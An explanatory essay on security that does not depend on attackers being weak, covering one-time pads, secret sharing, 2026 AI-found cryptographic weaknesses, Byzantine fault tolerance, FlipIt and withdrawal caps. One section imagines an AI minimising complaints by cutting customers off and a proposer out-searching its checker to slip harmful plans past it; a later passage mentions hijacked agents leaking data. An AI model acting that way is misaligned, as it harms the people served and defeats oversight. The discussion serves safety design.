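A detector that learns from known attacks can miss an unfamiliar one, and an attacker with more computing power can find one more easily. Some cryptographic methods avoid this weakness and hold against an attacker who can try every key and run any program for any length of time, because the data the attacker sees contains too little information to reveal the secret. Cryptographers call such guarantees unconditional, although they still depend on limits to what the attacker can see or steal.

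### Perfect secrecy

Suppose a general wants to send an army a one-bit message, 1 for "attack" or 0 for "wait". They have already met and tossed a fair coin to choose a secret key, also 1 or 0. The general sends the message unchanged if the key is 0 and flips it if the key is 1. The army knows the key, so it can recover the message.

A spy intercepts the transmitted bit, called the ciphertext. From other evidence, the spy already thinks there is a 70% chance that the message is "attack".

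| Message | Key | Ciphertext | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack (1) | 0 | 1 | 35% |
| Attack (1) | 1 | 0 | 35% |
| Wait (0) | 0 | 0 | 15% |
| Wait (0) | 1 | 1 | 15% |

A ciphertext of 1 leaves the first and last rows, which have a total probability of 50%. "Attack" accounts for 35 of those 50 points, so its probability is still 70%. The same holds for a ciphertext of 0. In general, if the spy starts with a probability p of "attack":

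P(attack, given a ciphertext of 1) = (p × ½) / (p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½) = p

Claude Shannon called this perfect secrecy. The spy can try both keys, but one gives "attack" and the other gives "wait", and the ciphertext gives no evidence for either.

The one-time pad extends the method to longer messages by using a new random key bit for every bit of the message. Trying every key on a 1,000-bit ciphertext produces every possible 1,000-bit message. According to the course chapter *Shannon’s Theory of Secrecy Systems*, Shannon's theory first circulated in 1945 in an internal Bell Labs memorandum that only a few cleared researchers could read.

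Perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. With fewer keys, an attacker can try every key on the ciphertext and rule out the messages that none of them produces. In practice the attacker usually learns far more. If a 128-bit key protects a page of English, nearly every wrong key produces gibberish, so the one readable result is almost certainly the message. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) notes that every method of encrypting long messages with a short key fails against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

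Secrecy does not prevent tampering. A spy who can alter the ciphertext can flip it, turning "attack" into "wait" or the reverse. To prevent this, the general and the army can also agree on two random six-digit codes, one for each message. The general sends the matching code with the ciphertext. A spy who flips the ciphertext must also replace the code with the other one, and has a one in a million chance of guessing it, however much computing power they have.

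### Secret sharing

A company that keeps one copy of a master key could lose it in a fire. If it keeps a copy in each of five offices, a thief has to rob only one. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes a way to reduce both risks.

To split a secret number, the company draws a straight line with a random slope that crosses the vertical axis at that number, and gives each office one point on the line. Only one line passes through any two points, so any two offices can draw it and read off the secret. One office alone cannot find the secret, because lines through its point cross the axis at every height.

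Shamir's scheme uses arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, which makes the guarantee exact. Suppose the secret is 7, the random slope is 3, and the numbers run from 0 to 10 before starting again at 0. The first office gets 7 + 3 = 10. The second gets 7 + 6 = 13, which wraps round to 2. Together they can subtract 10 from 2 to get −8, which wraps round to the slope, 3, and then subtract 3 from 10 to recover the secret, 7.

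The first office knows only its share, 10. The secret could be 0 if the slope is 10, or 1 if the slope is 9, and so on. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one of the 11 equally likely slopes, so the share does not change how likely each secret is.

A company can use a curve instead of the line to require more offices to cooperate. Three points determine a parabola, so any three shares are enough to recover the secret, while someone with only two learns nothing about it. In Shamir's example, a dishonest executive needs at least two accomplices to forge the company's signature.

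If three of five shares are enough, the company can lose two shares and still recover the secret. If thieves have a 10% chance of robbing each office, and the robberies are independent, they have a 0.9% chance of getting three or more shares. But if every office uses the same flawed safe, a thief who can open one can open them all, and the chance may be close to 10%.

Thieves might also rob one office a year until they have enough shares. To stop them, the company can periodically draw a new random curve that crosses the axis at zero, and add the curve's height at each share's position to that share. The secret stays the same, but shares stolen before the change no longer work with those stolen after it.

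### What these guarantees assume

The guarantees fail if the key is predictable or leaked, or if thieves capture too many shares. In the table, the spy again starts with a 70% estimate for each message and treats the messages as independent.

| Assumption | How it might fail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The key is random | The coin lands on 0 60% of the time | The spy's estimate changes to 78% or 61%, depending on the ciphertext |
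| Nobody reuses a key | The general uses one key bit for two messages, and the ciphertexts match | The spy is 84% sure that both messages are "attack" |
| Nobody leaks the key | A clerk photographs it | The spy can read the message |
| Thieves capture too few shares | They rob a third office when three shares are enough | They learn the whole secret |

None of these failures takes much computing power to exploit. The first is easy to overlook, because computers often make long keys by stretching a short random number. A program that turns a 128-bit number into a million-bit key can produce at most 2¹²⁸ different keys. An attacker with unlimited computing power can try them all, so perfect secrecy is lost even though the key is as long as the message.

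### Security that depends on hard problems

Few people use one-time pads, because the two sides must first share a secret key as long as all the messages they will ever send. Someone buying from an unfamiliar online shop has had no chance to do that. Most encryption therefore aims for computational security, which means that an attacker could find the secret in principle but would take too long to do so.

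In *Cryptography*, Stinson (1995) suggests calling a system computationally secure if the best algorithm for breaking it requires at least N operations, for some very large N. As with bits of security, researchers can count only the operations in the best attack they know.

A well-known example is RSA, a system from 1977 that lets strangers communicate without first meeting to agree on a key. Its security relies on the difficulty of working out which two prime numbers someone has multiplied together, as AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding those two factors from 3,233 takes longer. For a 2048-bit number, which has 617 digits, the best publicly known methods would take far too long on ordinary computers. But an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible factor.

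### How beliefs about hardness changed in 2026

In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two long-standing hypotheses about hard problems. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. Its textbook method has an exponent of 3, and the hypothesis was again that no method could lower it. The paper's methods have exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths.

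The improvement has no practical use yet. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, and the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the saving to reach half. These figures ignore the method's constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. Deployed encryption does not depend on either hypothesis.

However, researchers had proposed cryptographic schemes that depend on a related problem called Zero-k-Clique. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the new algorithm after an employee asked it to check and improve those schemes. Claude worked without human input and later verified the main results with proof-checking software. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) soon followed.

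The refutation also shows that beliefs about hardness can fail together. Researchers had linked dozens of problems by proving that a faster method for one would give a faster method for another. They treated these links as evidence that the problems were hard, since people had tried and failed to speed up so many of them. When one central problem turned out to be easier than expected, the hypotheses about many others also failed. If a designer had used two schemes for safety, one based on 3SUM and the other on shortest paths, both assumptions would have failed at once.

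Google DeepMind's work on RSA had more practical effect, though it refuted no general belief about factoring. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents working with cryptographers found cheaper ways to forge signatures made with old 1024-bit keys and to factor such keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки* (Antipov, 2026) reports a 3.5-fold cut in computing costs and about four billion queries for one forgery. That many queries would take 46 days at 1,000 a second and almost 13 years at ten a second. A limit on queries can therefore protect an old system for a while, even as the calculations get cheaper.

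A third case is HAWK, a proposed method for signing messages that was meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic reported that a researcher working with its Claude Mythos Preview model had found an attack that halved HAWK's effective key size. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that the work needed to recover a key for the smallest test version fell from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and its designers withdrew it from the competition for a US standard. No production system was at risk, because the review process caught the weakness before anyone relied on the scheme.

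In the most recent case, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on December 5 that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which use different mathematics to resist quantum computers. This case is harder to judge because the companies have not disclosed which algorithms are affected (CircleID, *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Cryptographic Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing*).

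| Finding in 2026 | What changed | Known effect on systems in use |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM and shortest paths | Two hypotheses are false | None |
| 1024-bit RSA | Known types of attack became cheaper | Old keys are weaker, but longer ones remain secure |
| HAWK | The scheme was far weaker than experts thought | None, since it was still a candidate |
| Weaknesses announced on December 5 | Undisclosed | No immediate threat, according to the companies |

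A false assumption makes a system breakable in practice only if the resulting attack reduces the computation needed by enough to eliminate the system's safety margin. An attack that reduces the computation by a factor of 67 million removes 26 bits of security. That would leave a 128-bit system with 102 bits, which is still too much for any computer to break, but it left the smallest version of HAWK with only 38.

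### Mosca's inequality

Three days before the companies' announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. British officials said there was "no immediate threat". Both messages can be right, because an attacker can record encrypted data now and decrypt it later. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose.

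Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, proposed a simple way to tell whether a defender has started too late. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to move to new encryption, and z the number of years until an attacker can break the old encryption. The defender is in trouble if:

x + y > z

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, the hospital needs five years to change its encryption, and a quantum computer powerful enough to break the current encryption will exist in 12 years. A record that the hospital sends just before the change must stay secret until year 15, but an attacker who has kept a copy can read it in year 12. Every other record sent between years two and five will also become readable too soon. If the hospital could finish the change in two years, all its records would stay secret for long enough.

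Old signatures are less of a problem, because an attacker who learns to forge them in year 12 gains little if everyone stopped accepting them in year 5.

American and British cybersecurity authorities aim to have quantum-resistant encryption in place by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). If a hospital switches then, records that must stay secret for ten years will all do so only if nobody can break the old encryption before 2041. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, so the old encryption would have to protect their data until mid-2037 to meet the same ten-year requirement.

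The inequality requires an estimate of z, which nobody knows. In 1994 Peter Shor discovered how a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently, but no existing machine is big or reliable enough to break RSA this way. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* reports that the estimated number of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) needed to break a 2048-bit key fell from a billion in 2012 to 20 million in 2019. Both estimates assumed hardware of the same quality, so the 50-fold drop did not depend on better machines. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* describes more recent results that could again bring forward the date when a quantum computer can break RSA.

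A defender can use a range of dates instead. Suppose the hospital thinks the break is equally likely to come any time from the start of 2030 to the end of 2049. If it changes its encryption at the start of 2031, there is a 55% chance that some of its records will become readable while they still need to be secret. Changing in mid-2027 would lower this to 37.5%. The chance can't fall much further, because a ten-year secret sent at the end of 2026 has a 35% chance of exposure, and no later change can protect a copy that an attacker already has.

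The inequality applies to any future break, including one that an AI system finds and ordinary computers can run. It also covers breaks of the new encryption, which rests on unproven assumptions too. ABC News reports that Anthropic's models separately found a theoretical method that could one day help crack encryption. Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that readiness depends on agility rather than faith in any one algorithm. If operators can easily replace a system's algorithm, y is small, and the system can cope with a shorter warning the next time beliefs about a problem's hardness change.

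### When limiting the attacker makes learning robust

Certified bounds for image classifiers cover every permitted change to an image, even one that no real attacker could find. Garg and colleagues proved that, if standard cryptographic assumptions are true, some learning problems have classifiers that are safe against attackers with limited computing power but not against unlimited attackers.

The first example from Garg and colleagues starts with an ordinary classifier that is wrong on, say, 5% of untouched images and on 60% when an attacker may change a small number of bits. They attach a digital signature to each image, a short string that only the holder of a private key can make but anyone with the public key can check. The new classifier answers as before if the signature is valid and otherwise refuses to answer. A refusal after tampering does not count as a success for the attacker.

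An attacker who alters the image now also has to forge a new signature. An attacker with limited computing power almost never succeeds, so the adversarial risk stays at about 5%. An attacker with unlimited computing power can try every possible signature until one passes the check. The signature is short, so replacing it uses little of the attack budget, and the risk is at least 60% once the budget includes the signature's bits.

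Each example also carries its own public key, so the classifier does not need to know a key in advance. However, an attacker could replace that key with one whose private key they hold. Garg and colleagues therefore encode the public key with enough redundancy that the classifier can recover the original after any change within the budget.

In the second example, the classifier must always answer. Half the examples contain many copies of a valid signature and are labelled 1. The rest contain many copies of an invalid one and are labelled 0. The classifier answers 1 if it finds any valid signature. An attacker can't change enough bits to spoil every valid copy, and one with limited computing power can't forge a signature, so the risk is close to zero. An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge one signature on every example labelled 0, which raises the risk to one half, the same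 as random guessing.

These examples show that a certified bound can be far too pessimistic about real attackers, but Garg and colleagues built them for that purpose, and whether the same gap exists for ordinary image recognition is an open question. The gap does not exist for some problems. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) that if the parts of an input are independent of each other, an attacker with limited computing power can find damaging changes to only a small share of those parts.

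Signatures would also be of limited use for a self-driving car. Its camera could sign each photograph, but an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign changes the scene before the camera photographs it, so the signature would still be valid.

Conversely, Garg and colleagues proved that if a classifier is noticeably safer against attackers with limited computing power than against unlimited ones, and people can efficiently generate examples and check the size of a change, then there must be problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. Like modern cryptography, this kind of robustness depends on the unproven assumption that such problems exist.

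### AI designs that stay safe at any level of power

Some AI safety researchers apply a similar standard to AI systems themselves. An AI system may become more powerful after its designers finish analyzing it, and they may not know by how much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the omnipotence test for this situation. Designers imagine that their system suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome, and ask whether the result would be a disaster. If it would, people are safe only because the system lacks knowledge or power, and Yudkowsky advises treating that as a flaw in the design.

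Suppose a company builds an AI system to minimise customer complaints. If the system can only answer emails, its best option may be to solve customers' problems. With unlimited power, it could eliminate complaints by cutting off every customer's phone and internet connection, so the design fails the test. A system that asked people before taking any drastic step might pass, as long as it did not manipulate their answers.

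Scott Garrabrant's 2018 essay *Robustness to Scale* divides the problem into three parts, including robustness to scaling up and to scaling down. A design is robust to scaling up if its safety does not depend on the system being too weak to do harm. It is robust to scaling down if it fails safely when the system is less capable than expected. A system that acts on its predictions of what people would approve of might not be robust to scaling down, because it could be safe with perfect predictions but dangerous with poor ones.

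Garrabrant's third requirement is robustness to relative scale, meaning that safety does not depend on two parts of a system being about equally capable. Suppose one part proposes plans and another checks them, and the checker misses one harmful plan in 1,000. If the first part proposes a single harmful plan, the plan has a 0.1% chance of getting through. If the first part becomes powerful enough to search through 10,000 harmful plans for one that the checker misses, its chance of finding one is over 99.9%, assuming that the misses are independent, even though the checker is as good as before.

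Perfect secrecy can be proved mathematically, but the omnipotence test is a thought experiment, and nobody has shown that a useful, general-purpose AI design passes it. One objection is that passing may be impossible, because a system might need a complete account of what people value, or a way to defer to them that stays reliable at any level of intelligence. If every useful design fails, the test can't be used to choose between them, just as minimax can't be used to choose between defences when none of them affects the worst case.

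The test may also reject designs that would be safe in practice. A translation program with access only to text might be dangerous if it were omnipotent, but it never will be. A similar standard would rule out almost all the encryption used on the internet, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could break it, yet that encryption has prevented a great deal of harm.

Yudkowsky's test is meant to find designs whose only safeguard is the system's lack of power, so that designers can look for a better safeguard. It does not assume that any system will become omnipotent. Garrabrant accepts that robustness to scale is very difficult to achieve and that people may have to rely on systems without it, but thinks they should do so knowingly and take care not to push those systems too far.

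That reply is reasonable, but "too far" is much harder to define for AI than for encryption. A cryptographer can estimate how much computing power the best known attack on a 128-bit key would take, and add bits for safety. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate the level of capability at which an AI design stops being safe. If a design fails the test, developers therefore need another way to limit what the system can do, and they have to check again whenever it becomes more capable.

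## Limiting the damage when an attack succeeds

Developers who cannot show that an AI design is safe at every level of power can still limit what the system can do. Similarly, defenders who do not know how strong an attacker is can assume that an attack will succeed somewhere, and arrange their own systems so that the attacker gains little from it. Security engineers call this "assumed breach". Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues recount in *FlipIt* (2013) that a senior NSA official said no network was impenetrable, and that the agency assumed attackers had already compromised parts of its own.

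A defender who plans to limit the damage from a successful attack relies on claims about the system's structure, such as that no single flaw gets an attacker past two particular barriers. The defender no longer has to claim that attackers are too weak to get in. Structural claims are easier to check than claims about attackers because defenders can inspect their own systems, but they may still be wrong.

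### Ten stores instead of one

Suppose a company keeps $10 million of goods in one store, and thieves have a 10% chance of getting in each year. The company could instead keep $1 million in each of ten stores. The benefit depends on how a break-in at one store affects the others.

| Arrangement | Average yearly loss | Chance of any loss | Chance of losing all $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store | $1 million | 10% | 10% |
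| Ten stores, and the company stops the thieves after the first | $100,000 | 10% | 0 |
| Ten stores, each with its own independent 10% chance | $1 million | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Ten stores, and one attack opens them all | $1 million | 10% | 10% |

Only the second arrangement caps the loss, at $1 million, however skilled the thieves are. If break-ins are independent, the company has more burglaries and loses as much on average as before, but almost never loses everything. If one attack opens all ten stores, separating the goods does not help.

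Even a small doubt about independence can greatly raise the estimated risk of losing everything. If there is a 1% chance that all ten locks share a flaw that thieves know about, and the break-ins are otherwise independent, the chance of losing everything is about 1%. That is a hundred million times higher than with full independence. Better locks would hardly change this figure unless they also made a shared flaw less likely.

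### Counting unknown flaws

The same question arises in computer networks, where an attacker often has to get through several machines to reach something valuable. A "zero-day" is a software flaw that attackers can use before anyone has disclosed and fixed it. Defenders cannot list such flaws, but Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013), in *k-Zero Day Safety*, propose counting how many an attacker would need:

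k = the smallest number of different unknown flaws on any route to the asset

Their simplest example has three machines: the attacker's computer, a company's web server and a private machine behind a firewall. Both company machines run the same remote-login program. None of the software has a known flaw, so an ordinary security scan would find the network safe. The table shows how many unknown flaws the attacker needs on each route to the private machine, before and after the company restricts which outside computers can reach the web server's login program.

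| Route | Anyone can reach the login program | Only approved computers can |
|---|---|---|
| Web software, then the private machine's login program | 2 | 2 |
| Login program on both machines | 1 | 2 |
| Firewall, then the private machine's login program | 2 | 2 |
| Value of k | 1 | 2 |

Without the restriction, k is 1 because a single flaw in the login program lets an attacker into both machines. Adding the restriction means the attacker also needs a flaw in the filter that enforces it.

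Running different software on each machine helps when an attacker has to break into all of them, but it can hurt when breaking into any one is enough. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, three web servers give access to the same private machine. An attacker needs to break into only one of them, so k stays the same whether the servers run one program or three. Variety may also make this first step easier. If an attacker has a 10% chance of knowing a flaw in any given program, the chance of getting into at least one server is 10% when all three run the same program and 27% when they run different ones.

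Adding a backup server can also make a network less secure, depending on where it is placed. In a network where k was 2, a backup server left k unchanged in one position and raised it to 3 in another. In a third position it lowered k to 1, because it gave attackers a new route to the original server.

The count does not measure how hard each flaw is to find. Suppose an attacker has the same independent chance of knowing a flaw in each program on the three-machine network.

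| Chance of knowing a flaw in each program | Chance of reaching the private machine when k is 1 | When k is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 44% |

Requiring a second flaw cuts the risk more than thirtyfold when flaws are rare, but barely helps when they are common, because every route needs the login flaw and the attacker probably knows at least one of the others. Wang and colleagues accept that defenders need a larger k when more zero-days are available. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, used four. AI may now be making flaws cheaper to find. In Anthropic's 2025 smart-contract simulation, a search that found two new flaws cost $3,476. Smart contracts are not login programs, but if a usable flaw in each program cost $2,000, a network with a k of 3 would cost about $6,000 to break.

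Finding k exactly can take impractically long on a large network, but checking whether k is at least some small number is much faster. The value of k also depends on which parts of the network the analyst assumes are already compromised. If any machine might have a hostile insider, an attacker needs no unknown flaws, so k is zero for every network and cannot help anyone choose between designs. Assuming a breach is therefore useful only if the defender assumes that some parts remain secure.

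### When captured machines lie

An attacker who captures a machine can make it give false answers. *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, describes generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, although some are traitors. With only spoken messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. Engineers now call a machine "Byzantine" if it may behave in any way.

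*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) applies this to a service that runs on several machines, each with its own copy of the data. The service needs at least 3f + 1 machines to withstand the capture of f of them, so a service with ten machines can withstand the capture of three.

Suppose there are n machines. The captured ones may stay silent, so the service must be able to carry on after hearing from only n − f. But the silent machines may be honest ones with slow connections, in which case f of those that replied may be lying. That leaves n − 2f honest replies, which must outnumber the f false ones:

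n − 2f > f, so n > 3f

If an attacker controls at most three of ten machines, the service waits for seven replies, at least four of which come from honest machines. With nine machines, it could wait for only six replies, and three of those could come from compromised machines, leaving no honest majority. A user accepts a result once four of the ten machines have given it, because at least one of the four must be honest.

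The guarantee holds even if captured machines coordinate to send false messages, but it assumes that the attacker lacks the computing power to forge the honest machines' signatures. Castro and Liskov also assume that machines fail independently, and they suggest using different software, operating systems, passwords and administrators for each one. Even that may not be enough. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog post about their paper, points out that programmers who work separately often make similar mistakes.

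If an attacker has a 10% chance of capturing each machine, and the captures are independent, the chance of capturing four or more out of ten is 1.3%. As with secret sharing, a flaw common to all the machines would remove this protection.

Copying data to more machines also makes it harder to keep secret, because any captured machine can leak what it holds. If captures are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten machines is captured is 65%. Secret sharing can protect some of the data, but not data that each machine must read to do its work.

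Honest machines also cannot detect when an attacker is using a legitimate user's account. Castro and Liskov note that the attacker could fill a shared file with garbage, and every honest machine would record it. Their system limits this damage by restricting what each user may do.

### Losing control and taking it back

A defender who cannot prevent break-ins can still shorten them. *FlipIt* is a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of something, such as a password. Either can take control at any time, the attacker by stealing the password and the defender by changing it, but each move uses up resources. Neither sees the other's moves as they happen, so the defender may not know that the attacker is in control.

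In the simplest version, both sides move at regular intervals, starting at random times. Suppose the defender changes the password every 10 days and the attacker steals it every 20. The attacker then steals the password in half of the defender's 10-day intervals. Each theft is equally likely to happen at any point in the interval, so it gives the attacker an average of 5 days of control. Over all the intervals, the attacker has control for an average of 2.5 days in every 10, and the defender has control the other 75% of the time.

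In general, if the defender moves at least as often as the attacker:

defender's share = 1 − (attacker's rate / (2 × defender's rate))

If the attacker and defender move equally often, each has control half the time. A defender who moves ten times as often as the attacker has control 95% of the time.

The result depends on the attacker not knowing the defender's timetable. An attacker who finds out when the defender last changed the password, and knows that changes come every 10 days, can steal it just after each change and keep control almost all the time. Van Dijk and colleagues show that the defender can prevent this by moving at random times, with the same chance of a move at every moment, so that knowing the time of the last move doesn't help the attacker predict the next. However, random timing lowers the defender's share of control against an attacker who moves at regular intervals.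 If the defender still moves twice as often as the attacker on average, the share falls from 75% to about 57%, because some gaps between changes are long.

A defender can also make attacks unprofitable by retaking control often enough. Suppose control of an account is worth $1,000 a day to a thief, and each theft of the password costs $20,000. The thief has to keep control for 20 days on average to break even. If the defender changes the password at regular intervals and the thief cannot predict the times, each theft gives control for at most half the interval on average, so changing the password more often than every 40 days makes the attack unprofitable. If AI cut the cost of a theft to $2,000, the defender would have to change the password more often than every four days.

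*FlipIt* measures the share of time that each side has control, which is a good measure of loss if damage builds up steadily. But control 1% of the time is enough for a thief who can copy a secret file in one minute, and changing the password afterwards does not undo the theft.

*FlipThem* extends the game to several resources, and the result depends on how many of them the attacker needs to control. If an attacker independently controls each of two accounts 25% of the time, they control at least one 44% of the time but both only 6% of the time.

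Regular recovery can also strengthen a group of machines. Castro and Liskov's *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* describes a system in which each machine restores itself on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects it, because a captured machine may behave perfectly while the attacker captures others. The service can survive any number of captures over its lifetime, as long as the attacker captures fewer than a third of the machines within any one short window, normally two to ten minutes. The guarantee therefore still depends on the attacker's speed. In a group of ten, an attacker who needs a day to capture each machine will never hold four at once, but one with a single program that works on all of them could capture four in seconds.

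### Caps, and the theft from Binance

On October 29, 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026) reports that investigators traced the transfers across ten blockchains. The money was therefore in many separate places, but the thieves could reach all of them in one attack.

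The next day, Binance published a preliminary explanation in its *Security Incident Update*. An attacker may have used an engineer's laptop to get into a service that could submit withdrawals, and Binance had found no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. Donnelly (2026) writes in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* that Binance's own systems signed every transfer. If so, stronger protection for the keys alone would not have prevented the theft, because the machines that held them signed requests that looked valid.

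A cap on withdrawals would have worked differently. If an independent system limits how much can leave per minute:

largest loss = cap per minute × minutes until someone stops the theft

According to Donnelly, most of the money left in about twenty minutes. With a cap of $10 million a minute, thieves could have taken at most $200 million in that time. This limit holds however skilled the thieves are, unless they can change the cap or the service they captured is the one that enforces it.

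The calculation also depends on someone noticing the theft. Thieves who took $10 million a minute for a whole day would get $14.4 billion, more than twice what Binance lost. An exchange can guard against this by keeping only a limited amount in wallets connected to the internet and requiring people to approve each refill. Thieves can then take only what is in those wallets unless someone approves another refill.

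Caps can also limit the harm from an AI agent that reads messages from strangers. Suppose a shop's agent can refund at most $2,000 a day in total. Even if every attempt to hijack it succeeds, the shop loses no more than $2,000 a day to fraudulent refunds, and it does not need to know how skilled the attackers are to rely on that limit. But the cap covers only refunds. If the agent can also read the customer list and send emails, an attacker could make it leak the whole list.

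Recovery reduced the damage from the Binance theft. The company announced that it had worked with others to freeze about $3 billion of the stolen assets. Donnelly estimates that the attacker still held $3.33 billion in assets that nobody can freeze, so the amount recovered may depend as much on which currencies the attacker took as on how quickly Binance reacted. The Straits Times' *Binance details US$3.6 billion in net outflows after cyber theft* (2026) reports that Binance had replaced about 95% of the stolen cryptocurrency from corporate, emergency and insurance funds, and would bear the losses itself, which protected customers but did not reduce the total loss.

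### Why shared flaws are hard to insure

A company without reserves on that scale might buy insurance instead. But an insurer's clients who use the same software may all claim at once, which makes their losses expensive to cover.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, and each has a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. The insurer will pay $10 million a year on average. If the losses are independent, its annual payments will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years, so a $20 million reserve is fairly safe. Now suppose all the clients use the same software, and there is a 1% chance each year that one attack hits them all. The average payment is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

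More clients would make the first insurer's payments more predictable relative to their size, but would only increase the second insurer's possible loss. To be sure of paying every claim, the second insurer needs a reserve fifty times as large, and has to charge clients for keeping that money available. It could instead limit its total payments to, say, $50 million. Clients would then need the insurance only in the year of an attack, when each would receive $50,000 for a $1 million loss.

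Past losses are also a poor guide to the reserve needed. Donnelly reports that another exchange, Bitget, lost $387 million in a similar attack in September 2026. A fund of five times that amount would have covered less than a third of Binance's loss the following month.

An insurer can ask which software its clients use and avoid covering too many that depend on the same product. This helps with dependencies that clients know about, but they may not know that two products from different companies contain the same borrowed code. An insurer that is unsure how its clients' losses are related can hold a larger reserve or offer less cover, but either choice makes insurance a weaker substitute for limiting the damage.

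### What the limits cost

The safest structure is often unusable. Wang and colleagues point out that a defender can make k infinite by disconnecting every asset from the network, though this has little practical value. Isolation had a high loss in the earlier table for the same reason.

Exchanges keep money online because customers want to withdraw it quickly. Donnelly reports that the wallet at the centre of the Binance theft had sent 18.9 million payments. At one minute each, checking them would have taken one person about 157 years of full-time work. Checking only large payments would take much less time, but thieves could split a large theft into small payments, so the exchange would also need a cap on the total.

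Withdrawal caps also delay honest customers. After Binance restored withdrawals, customers withdrew $3.6 billion more than they deposited. A cap of $10 million a minute would have let that much out in six hours. A cap of $1 million a minute would have limited a twenty-minute theft to $20 million, but the same withdrawals would have taken at least 60 hours. Customers who cannot withdraw their money may fear that it is gone.

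In Castro and Liskov's test, a file service that could withstand a captured machine was only 3% slower than an ordinary one. That figure leaves out the cost of buying and running the extra machines, and of giving each its own software and administrators. This separation makes it plausible that the machines would fail independently.

The value of splitting the $10 million of goods among ten stores depends on the structural claim. Suppose the split costs $300,000 a year. If the company can stop thieves after the first store, the split reduces the average loss by $900,000 and is clearly worth it. If break-ins are independent, the split does not reduce the average loss, but a company that could not survive losing $10 million might still pay for it. If one attack opens all ten stores, the company has wasted the $300,000.

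A defender can calculate a cap on losses without estimating how strong attackers are. To decide whether the cap is worth its cost, though, the defender usually needs some idea of how likely an attack is. Suppose a withdrawal cap would cost an exchange $20 million a year in lost business and reduce the loss from a major theft from $6.3 billion to $200 million. On average, the cap pays for itself if the yearly chance of such a theft is above about one in 300.
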